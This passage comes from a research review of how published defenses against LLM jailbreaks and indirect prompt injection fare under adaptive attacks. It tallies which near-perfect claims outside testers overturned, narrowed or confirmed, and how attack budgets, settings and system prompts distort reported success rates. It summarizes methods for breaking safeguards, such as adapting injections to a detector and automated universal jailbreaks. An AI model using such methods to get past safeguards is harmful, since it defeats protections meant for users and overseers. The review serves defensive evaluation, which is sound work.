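Seven months before the test of twelve defenses, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reported attacks that broke eight defenses. The attackers had white-box access to both the agent and the defense. On 100 cases where a tool's output contained a hostile instruction, the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defense.

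The experiment measures how much adapting an attack to a defense adds to the effect of optimizing it. With a perplexity filter on a Vicuna agent, strings optimized against the undefended agent succeeded in 24% of cases, and strings also optimized against the filter succeeded in 76%. On a Llama 3 agent that paraphrased incoming text, the rates were 8% and 54%. A detector from Protect AI flagged 61% of the plain injections but only 1% of those adapted to it on Vicuna.

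Not all eight of these broken defenses count as overturned near-perfect claims. Zhan and colleagues implemented general methods, such as warning the model or marking off untrusted text, and several had never looked nearly perfect in their tests. On Vicuna, unadapted attacks still succeeded 12% of the time even after the model was fine-tuned to resist them. Success rates were lower on the defended Llama agent, but they were only 9% without a defense. Two of the eight, the Protect AI detector and prompt sandwiching, are also among the twelve in the other study, so the two studies cover 18 defenses, not 20.

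### Outcomes for jailbreak defenses

The table includes only near-perfect claims, some of them stated as detection rates. It counts each defense once, by its strictest independent test. The outcome is open where independent testers used only attacks that the published figure didn't cover.

| Defense | Original claim | Strictest independent test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | 0% | 98% of requests | Overturned |
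| Circuit Breakers (Llama 3) | 3.8%, average of ten tests | 100% of requests, in single messages | Overturned |
| JBShield (Llama 3) | 0% under adaptive attack | 53.4% of cases, white-box | Overturned |
| Cygnet | 0.8%, average of ten tests | 70.4% of requests, human testers | Narrowed to single messages |
| Constitutional Classifiers | 4.4% of held-out attacks | Automated universal jailbreaks | Narrowed to attackers with smaller budgets |
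| SmoothLLM | Under 1% of requests, GCG | Little or no benefit against fluent jailbreaks | Open |
| Erase-and-Check | All 120 plain requests detected | Little or no benefit against fluent jailbreaks | Open |
| Perplexity and length classifier | 355 of 359 machine-made attacks caught | A simpler version caught no fluent jailbreaks | Open |
| Semantic Smoothing | 2% of requests, GCG | Little or no benefit against fluent jailbreaks | Open |
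| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 0% of prepared GCG messages | Mixed results against fluent jailbreaks | Open |

Five defenses have a verdict. Outsiders overturned three of the claims, narrowed two and confirmed none. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the share overturned is wide, from 15% to 95%. The share also depends on whether Cygnet, which builds on Circuit Breakers, counts as a separate defense. If it doesn't, three of four claims were overturned.

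The count depends even more on how the claim is worded. On the papers' own measures, three out of five claims were overturned. But if a reader takes the results to mean that hardly anyone can jailbreak the defended model, all ten fail, because even the five open cases let through fluent prompts that people had already posted online.

### Outcomes for prompt-injection defenses

Some newer defenses against injection limit what the agent can do instead of trying to recognize hostile text. CaMeL fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted text, and it checks where the contents of each tool call came from. Progent checks every tool call against a list of permissions, which a language model writes and can update as the agent works.

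*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives the developers' claims for both, along with the original claim and re-test results for SecAlign, a predecessor of MetaSecAlign. The figures for MetaSecAlign and Data Sentinel come from the 2025 test of twelve defenses, and the re-test results for CaMeL and Progent come from Ma and colleagues.

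| Defense | Original claim | Strictest independent test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign | 2% on AgentDojo | 96% | Overturned |
| Data Sentinel | Almost no attacks missed | Bypassed every time | Overturned |
| SecAlign | Near zero | 46% and 88% on two benchmarks | Overturned |
| Progent | 1.0% on AgentDojo | Up to 8.2% on AgentDojo, 15.2% on newer tasks | Narrowed to certain models and tasks |
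| CaMeL | No successful attacks within its threat model | 0% to 1.8% | Held |

Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses on five models. An AI model wrote each injection and had six rounds to improve it, using only its success rate as feedback. None of the team had worked on CaMeL or Progent, but some had helped develop PIGuard, DRIFT and ROPE, so the results for those three don't count as independent.

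CaMeL's is the only near-perfect claim in either table that held, but the defense reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed, from 66.7% to 26.3% with GPT-4o mini. On AgentDyn, a newer and more open-ended set of tasks, the benchmark's developers found that CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks. That is close to what Maple and colleagues call vacuous safety, though CaMeL needs policies written for each setting and might do better with suitable ones. The attack procedure used to test the claim was also fairly weak. Against PIGuard on AgentDojo, it never succeeded more than 28% of the time, while the 2025 search reached 71%, though on another model.

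Progent's result is unusual because adapting the attack hardly helped. The highest attack success rates against it, 8.2% and 15.2%, both came from AgentDojo's old fixed attack, while the adapted injections reached only 7.7% and 12.7% on the same model. Narisetty and colleagues found a similar pattern on a small Qwen model, where Progent cut the average success rate from 25.8% to 4.2% and their own adaptive attack reached 2.6%. The 4.2% is an average over three sets of tasks, including one where no attack worked even without a defense. Over the other two, the rate was about 6.4%, just above the cut-off for a near-perfect result. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds its own security tools on this kind of defense, but they acknowledge that their attack may have been weak.

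The table leaves out PIGuard and MELON because their 0% scores on Gemini 2.5 Pro come from the 2025 study's fixed-attack test, which their developers did not run. Counting both as overturned claims would change the total from three out of five to five out of seven.

### Overclaims and stretched results

A failed re-test can mean that the paper claimed too much or that its readers did. The Circuit Breakers and SmoothLLM papers described their defenses more broadly than their tests justified. But Alon and Kamfonas stated the limits of their perplexity classifier, so anyone who cites it as a general defense overstates an accurate result.

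Whether StruQ counts as an overturned near-perfect claim depends on which secondary account one reads. Narisetty and colleagues list it among defenses that originally reported near-zero attack success rates, but the chart in the 2025 study gives its earlier result as 62%, a figure that can include weak optimized attacks. Both accounts may be right if the low rates applied only to fixed attacks.

A low initial attack success rate can also be partly due to the model. Nasr and colleagues write that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. Their detailed results show that the 1% comes from Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model that already resisted most fixed attacks without Spotlighting.

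Some papers also overstate the results of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues write in their abstract that adaptive attacks broke twelve defenses with over 90% success, but the original study claimed that rate only for most of the twelve, and the attack success rate against PIGuard was 71%. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes the same study as extending earlier findings to jailbreak defenses, but ten of the twelve defenses were against prompt injection. A base rate estimated from such summaries would be too high and would mostly reflect prompt injection defenses rather than jailbreak defenses.

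One of Munirathinam's own injection detectors caught 19 of 20 attacks, but it caught none after he adapted them to it. He now presents it as a detector for attackers who don't know how it works, a narrow claim that the adaptive test doesn't contradict.

### What twelve out of twelve shows

Nasr and colleagues broke every defense they tested. Suppose the twelve were a random sample from a large group of defenses, of which a share θ would fail the same test. The chance that all *n* defenses in a sample fail is θ^*n*. The lower limit of a two-sided 95% interval is the value of θ at which that chance is 2.5%, so

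θ = 0.025^(1/*n*).

For twelve defenses this gives about 74%. The limit drops quickly as the count becomes more selective.

| What one counts | Failures | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| All defenses in the 2025 test | 12 of 12 | 74% |
| Its prompt-injection defenses | 10 of 10 | 69% |
| Defenses whose developers' figures clearly met the 5% cut-off | 4 of 4 | 40% |
| Its jailbreak defenses | 2 of 2 | 16% |

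The four defenses in the third row are RPO, Circuit Breakers, MetaSecAlign and Data Sentinel. Some of the other defenses never came with a comparable claim. Prompt sandwiching, for instance, comes from an online guide, and one of the study's authors wrote the version the study cites.

The formula also assumes that each defense is independent evidence. Three of the detectors in the test are small classifiers trained in much the same way, so an attack that beats one will probably beat the others. If the twelve defenses count as only four independent cases, one for each family, the lower limit is again 40%.

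### Why the tested defenses are not a random sample

Testers choose defenses that people have heard of, that have usable code and that they think they can learn from attacking. Nasr and colleagues, for example, said they left out "plan-then-execute" defenses. If they had included the three they named (CaMeL, IPIGuard and Tool Filter) and broken none, the result would have been twelve out of fifteen, or 80%, with an interval from 52% to 96%.

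Failed attacks are also less likely to be published, because editors and reviewers seldom want papers about them. Suppose researchers publish a successful attack *w* times as often as an unsuccessful one. The true odds that a defense fails are the observed odds divided by *w*. The lower limit of 74% corresponds to odds of about 2.8 to 1. If *w* is 3, the limit falls to 48%, and if *w* is 10, it falls to 22%. Nobody has measured *w* for this field. A study can avoid this bias by fixing its list of targets in advance and reporting every result.

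The choice of which defenses to re-test can also hide failures. Well-known defenses from leading conferences may be better than average, and testers have little reason to attack obscure ones. Developers sometimes discover failures themselves, and these never appear in lists of re-tests. A second detector by Munirathinam had a perfect score on a synthetic benchmark that he released with it. On 50 new business documents, 30 with hidden injections, it scored zero. He published both results, but a less candid developer could have published only the first.

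Most defenses are never re-tested. Carlini and colleagues count over thirty peer-reviewed image defenses that later work showed to be ineffective, equal to about 2% of the 1,652 papers they identified as possibly about defenses. The comparison is rough because some of those papers are not about defenses and others repeat the same idea, but the tested share is clearly small, even in a field with a decade of re-tests.

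### Estimates for the untested defenses

Let *t* be the share of near-perfect claims that outsiders have tested, *r* the share of those that failed, and *u* the share of untested claims that would fail. The overall failure rate is

*tr* + (1 − *t*)*u*.

The table shows this rate for an *r* of 90%.

| Share tested | If 90% of untested claims would fail | If 50% would | If 20% would |
|---|---|---|---|
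| 2% | 90% | 51% | 21% |
| 20% | 90% | 58% | 34% |
| 50% | 90% | 70% | 55% |

When outsiders have tested only 2% of claims, any estimate of how many would be overturned depends almost entirely on what is assumed about the other 98%. Testing even a small random sample of the untested claims would improve the estimate far more than further re-tests of famous defenses, which would barely change it.

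The number of defense papers that include an adaptive test also matters, because a defense that has survived one is less likely to fail the next. The available statements rely on examples instead of a count. Nasr and colleagues say that most defenses no longer face strong adaptive attacks, and cite eight papers that reused fixed lists of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues state in their abstract that developers have validated every action-limiting defense only on fixed attacks, but later acknowledge that Progent's developers had run adaptive attacks, which succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time.

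Untested defenses that rely on prompts, filters or training may resemble the tested ones, because many follow the same few recipes. The attacks that broke the twelve defenses were also general methods that needed little redesign for each target. Zhan and colleagues, working separately with other attacks and models, also broke every defense they tested. If such a defense claims to stop attacks in general but has been tested only against fixed ones, a failure rate of roughly 70% to 90% against a well-resourced adaptive attacker is a reasonable guess. This estimate is a judgment based mainly on evidence from prompt injection.

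The share of claims overturned would be lower for weaker attackers and for models that resist attacks on their own. With the small budget that Ma and colleagues allowed, injections succeeded only 1.8% of the time against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, so nearly any defense added to it would have kept a near-perfect score.

The guess doesn't apply to narrow claims, such as one about GCG strings alone, or to defenses that limit an agent's actions. Of the two such defenses with independent tests, one claim held up and the other held up in part, but two cases are too few to estimate how often these claims are overturned.

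## Which reporting practices go with results that hold

Outside researchers have reached a verdict on ten near-perfect claims so far. They overturned six (RPO, Circuit Breakers, JBShield, MetaSecAlign, Data Sentinel and SecAlign), narrowed three (Cygnet, Constitutional Classifiers and Progent) and confirmed one (CaMeL). If careful reporting predicts which results last, the papers whose claims were confirmed or narrowed should show more of it than those whose claims were overturned.

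The table gives clear examples of seven practices. A defense missing from a row may still have followed that practice to some degree.

| Practice | Followed, but outsiders overturned the claim | Followed, and the claim was narrowed or held |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit threat model | Circuit Breakers | Constitutional Classifiers, CaMeL |
| Stated attacker effort or budget | No clear example | Constitutional Classifiers |
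| Held-out attacks | Circuit Breakers | Constitutional Classifiers, Cygnet |
| Adaptive test by the authors | JBShield, Data Sentinel | Progent |
| Outside test with rewards | No clear example | Constitutional Classifiers |
| False refusal rate | Circuit Breakers | Constitutional Classifiers |
| Released code or open access | Circuit Breakers, MetaSecAlign | CaMeL, Constitutional Classifiers (public demo) |

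Most rows have examples on both sides. The two that don't each depend on a single defense from a single company.

### Threat models and stated effort

The Circuit Breakers claim was limited to single messages, but Nasr and colleagues broke the defense within that limit. Stating a threat model determines which tests are fair, but it does not strengthen the defense.

The first Constitutional Classifiers paper made a more specific claim, that several thousand hours of work had produced no universal jailbreak that got answers to ten CBRN questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give. Because the claim specified a subject, an amount of effort and a level of detail, later testers could correct each separately. They found that usable versions of the system could be broken with less work, and that an automated search could find a universal jailbreak when the human participants had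 not. The original finding is still true of the prototype and gives readers some idea of what it withstood. If a paper says only that its defense stops jailbreaks, there are no such terms to correct, and one strong attack can refute the whole claim.

Part of this advantage arises because a claim about fewer subjects, attackers or hours can be proved wrong in fewer ways, which makes it more likely to be true regardless of how good the defense is. For example, most re-tests can't contradict Alon and Kamfonas's figure for their perplexity classifier because it covers only machine-generated attacks.

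The Constitutional Classifiers paper also reports how many hours people spent trying to break the system, but it doesn't state how many hours or queries the system should withstand. An operator needs that limit to decide how quickly to ban a suspicious account.

### Held-out and adaptive tests

Circuit Breakers and Constitutional Classifiers did well on attacks absent from their training data, but attackers later bypassed both by studying the defense and revising their attacks.

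Adaptive tests are meant to anticipate such attackers, but re-evaluations overturned two of the three clear examples in the table, JBShield and Data Sentinel, about the same share as among all ten claims. A broader definition of adaptive testing would raise that share, because it would include Zou and colleagues, who also optimized their embedding attack on the defended model.

Developers who test their own defense can stop as soon as an attack fails. In 2019, Nicholas Carlini, Anish Athalye and colleagues suggested a way to catch this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide for people who test image classifiers. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defense, should do at least as well as any static attack, because the attacker can always use the static one instead. If the adaptive attack does no better, it may be faulty.

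This check raises doubts about some reassuring results for language models. The adaptive strings that Robey and colleagues made to attack SmoothLLM worked no better than ordinary GCG strings. Ma and colleagues' adapted injections against Progent did slightly worse than AgentDojo's old fixed attack. The defenses may have resisted the adaptive attacks, but weak attacks would produce the same results.

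A 0% result, like JBShield's, is even less informative because it doesn't show whether the attack could succeed against anything. The developers could have gradually loosened the detector's thresholds and reported the point at which the attack began to work. If it still failed with the detector almost switched off, readers would know to distrust the attack.

### Rewards, refusals and access

Of the ten claims, only the one for Constitutional Classifiers has a clear record of outside tests with prize money, and Anthropic judged those tests itself. A bounty that ends without a winner is useful evidence if the developer publishes how many people took part, how long they worked and what would have counted as a win. It doesn't rule out universal jailbreaks, which other experts did find in the two-stage version of Constitutional Classifiers.

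Rewards also depend on people being able to report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. If they are right, some successful attacks never reach the developer, and receiving few reports is weak evidence that a defense works.

A false refusal rate shows whether a defense refuses too many harmless requests, as the first Constitutional Classifiers prototype did, though it doesn't directly measure resistance to attacks. Everyday requests like those used for Circuit Breakers rarely touch sensitive subjects, so testing with them can miss excessive refusals.

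Companies sometimes deliberately accept more false refusals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless cybersecurity requests that the classifiers block anyway, and states that the company made it much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The updated classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic gives no rate for this, so readers can't tell how much the block rate of over 99% for Amazon's technique depends on a stricter threshold.

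Testers mostly attack defenses they can run themselves, so a count of overturned claims will tend to make releasing code and weights look like a worse practice than it is.

### Why the comparison doesn't show cause

With ten cases, chance can produce almost any pattern. One defense clearly had an outside test with rewards, and it was among the four whose claims outsiders did not overturn. If rewards made no difference, that would happen 40% of the time. A pattern would be striking only if all four of these claims had followed some practice and none of the other six had, which would happen by chance 1 time in 210. Even that result would need some discounting, because the table compares seven practices and people could define each of them in several ways.

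Differences in resources are a bigger obstacle to crediting the reporting practices. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5, partly by moving staff from other teams. A company that can do this can also afford bounties, large sets of held-out attacks and repeated repairs. Its defenses might last longer because it has more staff and computing power, and the same budget might also explain its careful reporting.

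Causation could also run the other way, since developers who believe their defense is strong have less to fear from inviting outsiders to attack it. The type of defense also matters. CaMeL restricts what an agent can do, while most of the overturned defenses try to recognize or resist hostile text. Constitutional Classifiers runs on a hosted service, so outsiders can't use its weights to compute an attack the way they can with Circuit Breakers.

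A fairer comparison would take defenses of one type from similar teams, some that used a given reporting practice and some that didn't, and give outside testers the same budget for each defense. Nobody has done this for jailbreak defenses. Until someone does, the best reason to want these practices is that they let readers work out what a result covers. They are much less useful for predicting whether the result will hold.

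### Queries, computing, hours and dollars

An attacker's budget can look large or small depending on the unit. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers took many queries and a lot of experts' time, but the queries cost only a few hundred dollars.

| Unit | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 800 per scenario in the 2025 test of twelve defenses | Skill, and any work done on the attacker's own computers |
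| Computing | 24 hours on a cluster, which Nasr and colleagues use as a yardstick | Skill, and whether the attacker can get the weights or a good substitute |
| Hours of work | About 4,720 hours in the first Constitutional Classifiers bounty | Who did the work, and how much of it was repeated |
| Dollars | $58 for a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 | The cost of building the tools, and later price changes |

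Queries are the easiest unit to count and the most useful to a company that runs a hosted model, because it can limit them. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, a September 2026 comparison by Luo and Han of the National University of Singapore, shows why a fair comparison gives attacks equal numbers of queries. They gave every attack in a group the same number of queries per harmful request, so an attack with several variants repeated each one fewer times. They counted a request as broken if any of its queries succeeded, which means extra queries would have given an attack more chances to succeed.

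They also sent the plain request, with no jailbreak, the same number of times. On Vicuna, this worked for 58% of requests within five tries and 98% within 80. TAP, one of the automated attacks, reached only 75% with its 80 queries, which was worse than repeating the plain request. On GPT-4o, 80 plain tries worked for 11% of requests, while the best attack in the same group worked for 87%. Without the plain requests for comparison, TAP's 75% on Vicuna would look like evidence of a dangerous attack.

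The same control shows that a success rate at one query budget can't be reliably converted into a rate at another. With GPT-3.5, plain requests worked for 46% of goals within five tries. If every request had the same chance of success on each try, the rate would have reached 84% within 15 tries and almost 100% within 80. The measured rates were 56% and 67%, so a developer has to measure and publish the rate at several budgets.

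When attackers have their own copy of a model, computing power is the natural measure of their effort. Papers are hard to compare when effort is reported in search steps, since 500 steps of one search may take far more work than 500 steps of another. Hours on a named type of graphics processor would be clearer, but they would still overstate security against an attacker who thinks of a trick that needs no search.

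Counting hours of human work captures ingenuity that the other units miss, but a total across many people can mislead. The 183 active participants in the first Constitutional Classifiers bounty spent an average of about 26 hours each. In the later bounty on the previous generation, the four universal jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours. The systems and questions were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a total like the first bounty's 4,720 hours can come mostly from people who stopped at about the point where a successful attacker would have finished. A developer could avoid this problem by publishing how the hours were distributed among participants, including the most hours any one person spent.

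Stating an attack's cost in dollars lets readers compare automated and human attacks, if someone puts a price on the human time. People outside the field can also understand dollar figures. But the figures go out of date quickly because computing and model access prices change, and they depend on the attacker's aim. For Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a cost of $24 for cyberattacks alone and $58 for a search across all five domains, presumably because an attacker with one aim can test each candidate in one domain instead of five.

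If a developer reports only the effort needed to find a jailbreak, in whatever unit, that figure shows how long the defense holds before anyone shares one.

### The 2019 guide and JailbreakBench

Many of the practices in the table come from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Carlini, Athalye and their colleagues ask researchers to state a precise threat model, attack their own defense adaptively, report performance on ordinary inputs, and release the code and trained models. They also suggest checking the attack itself by plotting its success rate against the attacker's budget. The rate should never fall as the budget grows, and the attack should nearly always succeed with an unlimited budget.

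For images, the budget is usually how much an attacker may alter each pixel. A jailbreak has no equivalent, since an attacker can replace the whole message, so the plot has to show queries, compute or hours instead. The unlimited case also needs rethinking, because a defense that blocks every message would resist even an unlimited attacker.

JailbreakBench, which Patrick Chao, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, provides shared materials for testing attacks and defenses. It pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on similar subjects, which makes its test for unnecessary refusals harder than one based on everyday questions. It also fixes the system prompts and scoring method, and collects the exact text of published attacks so that other researchers can rerun them. This removes several of the differences that make success rates hard to compare.

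The original comparison of defenses on JailbreakBench was a static test because it reused attacks prepared against undefended models. A developer who follows the benchmark exactly can get an easily reproducible result and still learn little about how a defense performs against an attacker who adapts to it.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* has the same limit. It uses JailbreakBench's harmful requests and clearly states its threat model, in which a user sends single messages and sees only the model's text. For attacks that need weights, it reuses text prepared on other models. It adds the equal query budgets and the plain control, and reports the change in ordinary usefulness alongside the change in attack success. These additions would improve almost any comparison of defenses, whichever attacks it uses.

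Another proposal is to publish results from before and after a company adds its safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, on FAR.AI's website, argues that the first result shows what a model could do if misused and the second shows how well the safeguards work under attack. A low attack success rate with safeguards is weak evidence that they work if the model couldn't have given useful help even without them.

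### Reporting many attack settings

Most automated attacks have settings, such as the number of rounds or the instructions given to the attacking model. Researchers usually report one combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that a paper should report the mean and the best result over all the settings tried, plus the share of requests on which at least one setting worked, which they call union coverage. They also propose a variant sensitivity measure (VSM):

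VSM = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate.

The measure is zero if all settings work equally well and close to one if a single setting accounts for nearly all of the attack's success. The tests covered two attacks on 100 HarmBench requests, using small models without added defenses. PAIR had nine settings, and the other attack, which disguises requests in a code, had 36.

| Attack and model | Mean rate | Best rate | Union coverage | VSM |
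|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Mistral 7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% | 0.425 |
| PAIR on Qwen3 0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | 0.312 |
| Coded requests on Mistral 7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% | 0.803 |
| Coded requests on Qwen3 0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% | 0.864 |
| Coded requests on Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% | 0.842 |

For the model in the last row, someone who averaged over the 36 settings could report an attack success rate of 2.7%, well under the 5% cut-off for a near-perfect claim, even though the model was jailbroken on 43 of 100 requests. The average in the Circuit Breakers paper combined different attacks in a similar way.

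Maple, Kumar and Tapwal argue that researchers should keep reporting the best rate but also report the rates for the other settings they run. They answer the objection that the best rate shows what an attacker can really do by pointing out that different settings break different requests, so an attacker who tries several will do better than the best one alone. They add that reporting every setting takes little extra work, because researchers usually run many before choosing one.

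The new measures have two problems. VSM depends on which settings a researcher includes. Adding nine settings that never succeed to the nine for PAIR on Mistral would halve the mean and raise VSM from 0.425 to about 0.71, although the attack would be the same. Union coverage across 36 settings takes at least 36 queries per request, and the study did not repeat the best setting 36 times for comparison, so some of the increase from 81% to 100% may come from having more tries. Luo and Han's rule of a fixed total number of queries would largely solve this second problem.

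Union coverage at a stated budget is the most useful of these figures for evaluating a defense, because an attacker can change settings. The mean mostly measures how much the choice of setting matters.

### Reporting more than one system prompt

Developers usually test a defense under one system prompt, often a blank or default one, but companies that build products on a model write their own. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, measured how much changing the system prompt matters. They prepared attacks on seven open models under the default prompt, then sent the same attack text under prompts that gave the model one of five personalities. The personality prompts were unrelated to safety, and without an attack the models refused every harmful request under all of them.

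One attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded on 2% of requests under the default prompt and 58% when the prompt described a conscientious personality. Changing the prompt could also lower the success rate, which fell from 54% to 2% for a different attack on Llama 3.1 8B. Park and colleagues also tested Llama 2 13B with 15 role prompts that people had shared online, for roles such as translator or mathematics teacher. The success rate started at 14% and changed by between −10 and +50 percentage points, depending on the role prompt.

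Park and colleagues emphasize that at least one personality raised the attack success rate in 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack. This count doesn't show that models are especially safe under their default prompt. If the default were just one of six interchangeable prompts, another prompt would have the highest rate in five cases out of six, or 17 to 18 of the 21. The size of the changes is the important result, because it means that a near-perfect rate under one prompt may not apply to a product that uses another.

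To summarize the variation, they propose a state sensitivity indicator,

SSI = 1 − 2 × the standard deviation of the success rates,

with the rates written as fractions. For Llama 2 7B, the six rates under the strongest example were 2%, 14%, 58%, 16%, 10% and 44%. Their standard deviation is 0.20, so the SSI is 0.60. A value of 1 means that the rate never changes.

An attack success rate can be stable across prompts and still be high. Vicuna had the highest SSI, 0.977, because the same attack succeeded on 94% to 98% of requests under every prompt. Park and colleagues therefore present the SSI as a supplement to the attack success rate. For a company choosing a defense, the highest attack success rate across realistic prompts would be more informative than the SSI or the average rate.

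The Resilience Gap, the difference between a model's safety in normal use and its safety under attack, has a similar weakness. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduced it for an early version of the consortium's jailbreak benchmark. A model that gave harmful answers to half of all requests both in normal use and under attack would have a gap of zero, so measures of change like this one need to be reported with the underlying rates.

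Park and colleagues tested older, small models without added defenses, so the size of the system prompt's effect on current systems is unknown. The prompt may still have affected one of the re-tests above, since Li and colleagues may have given Cygnet a different one from that used in its original tests. Keeping the system prompt fixed, as JailbreakBench does, makes a comparison fair, while testing several prompts shows how widely the result holds. A developer can do both by publishing the prompts and the rate under each.

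### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the July 2026 price comparison. Under the standard, developers of leading models should protect against known, easily available jailbreaks in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Timm and colleagues based it on defenses that other companies already use and have described publicly, so a developer that fails can't argue that the necessary methods don't exist.

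Timm and colleagues state that failing the standard shows a lack of state-of-the-art security, but passing it guarantees nothing. Version 1.0 leaves out adaptive attacks, which they plan to consider for later versions.

Timm and colleagues estimate that the known techniques they use as building blocks can be combined into more than 100 million different attacks, far more than they could run. If 1,000 random attacks include no universal jailbreak, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If those 1,000 were a fair sample of the whole set, as many as 300,000 of the 100 million could be universal. The dollar figure reflects this uncertainty better than a count of zero because it is only a minimum.

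Random search did at least identify the weakest areas. For the two models with universal jailbreaks, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, random attacks succeeded most in nearly the same areas as the expert's attacks (a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations of model and area). A simple automated test can therefore help a developer decide where to work first.

FAR.AI's two documents also show that a summary can easily make a result sound broader than it is. The announcement says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked "across every domain we tested". In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of finding an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and most of the attacks found by random search were universal in only one. The technical report is the better source for such a figure, even when the same group wrote the summary.

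### The severity framework reported in June 2026

All the proposals above count successful attacks without measuring how much harm each could do. The export controls on Claude Fable 5 made that omission a political problem. On June 18, 2026, the White House and Anthropic reportedly began drafting a joint framework for assessing such risks, according to a Miami Herald timeline that cites Politico.

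A draft appeared under Anthropic's name. On June 30, the company said it was working on a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported the draft's publication on July 4. Anthropic calls the document an "early draft" and mentions feedback from the government, but doesn't name the White House as a co-author. It is unclear how much of the text came from the reported joint effort, and the White House does not appear to have published its own version.

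In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed the industry scale that Ferreira describes. Its criteria overlap heavily with those in Anthropic's draft, which suggests the scale grew out of the same work.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed a voluntary scheme for testing what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, writes that only the participating companies will see the details of the administration's voluntary review of models before release. Outsiders therefore can't check whether participants are asked to follow any of the practices discussed here.

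Anthropic's draft covers only cybersecurity. It rates a jailbreak from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical) by adding up scores on four questions:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

If the answer to the first question is "not at all", the rating is 0 whatever the other scores are. Reviewers can raise the total if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

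Because of the first question, a jailbreak's rating depends on when it is rated. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw, but it would score 0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

The rule also favors Anthropic in the dispute that led to the draft. The company says that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report, and that several could find the same software flaws. If so, the jailbreak that led the government to restrict Fable 5 would probably score at or near 0. That score may well be right, but it would be more convincing if someone other than the model's developer assigned it.

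The scale rates individual jailbreaks, not whole defenses, but developers could improve their reports by using it to state how many jailbreaks testers found at each level and how much effort the search took. Answering its last two questions would also require them to separate the skill needed to find a jailbreak from the skill needed to use it, a distinction that attack success rates and hour counts don't capture.

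## Checking a new claim step by step

Imagine that a company announces Sluice, a classifier that reads each message to a chatbot and blocks those it identifies as jailbreaks. The company says that none of 300 attacks got through. According to its paper, the company applied three published jailbreak methods to each of 100 harmful requests and sent each resulting message once. Sluice blocked 260 of the messages. The chatbot responded to the other 40, and an automated judge marked none of those responses as harmful.

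### Restating the claim

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that a threat model describe the attacker, what counts as a success, and which harmful requests the result should represent. For Sluice, a success is a response that the judge marks as harmful, and the requests come from a public collection. The attacker sends one message, gets no second try and doesn't know that Sluice exists. The claim is therefore much narrower than a claim to stop jailbreaks. It is that three known methods, each tried once per request by someone unaware of the defense, produced nothing that the judge marked as harmful.

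Published threat models can be more precise than this. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt-injection competition in which the attacker controls a fixed part of one email, file or web page. The attacker also sees the conversation so far and knows exactly which action to trigger, but cannot reply to the agent.

The requests need checking too, because some collections include questions that are not clearly harmful. In one set of supposedly forbidden prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten about political activities and found that only one clearly broke OpenAI's rules. A classifier that blocked all ten would get a perfect score on them, even though some of the questions it refused were legitimate.

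Sluice checks one message at a time, so it relies on the assumption that a harmful purpose is recognizable within a single message. The company never tested that assumption, because all three methods put the whole request in one message. Conversations in which the purpose emerges gradually would test it.

### The judge and the undefended model

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarizing evidence on the harms of medical treatments, recommends that when a study finds no harm, readers ask how thorough its methods for detecting harm were, how many patients it included, and how long the researchers studied them.

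For Sluice, the detection question is whether the judge missed any successful attacks. It reported none, so missed successes are the only errors it could have made. If the judge recognizes a share *s* of real successes, any upper limit calculated from its count of zero must be divided by *s*. With only 40 responses, it is easier to have people read them all. We'll assume two people do this and find no harmful help.

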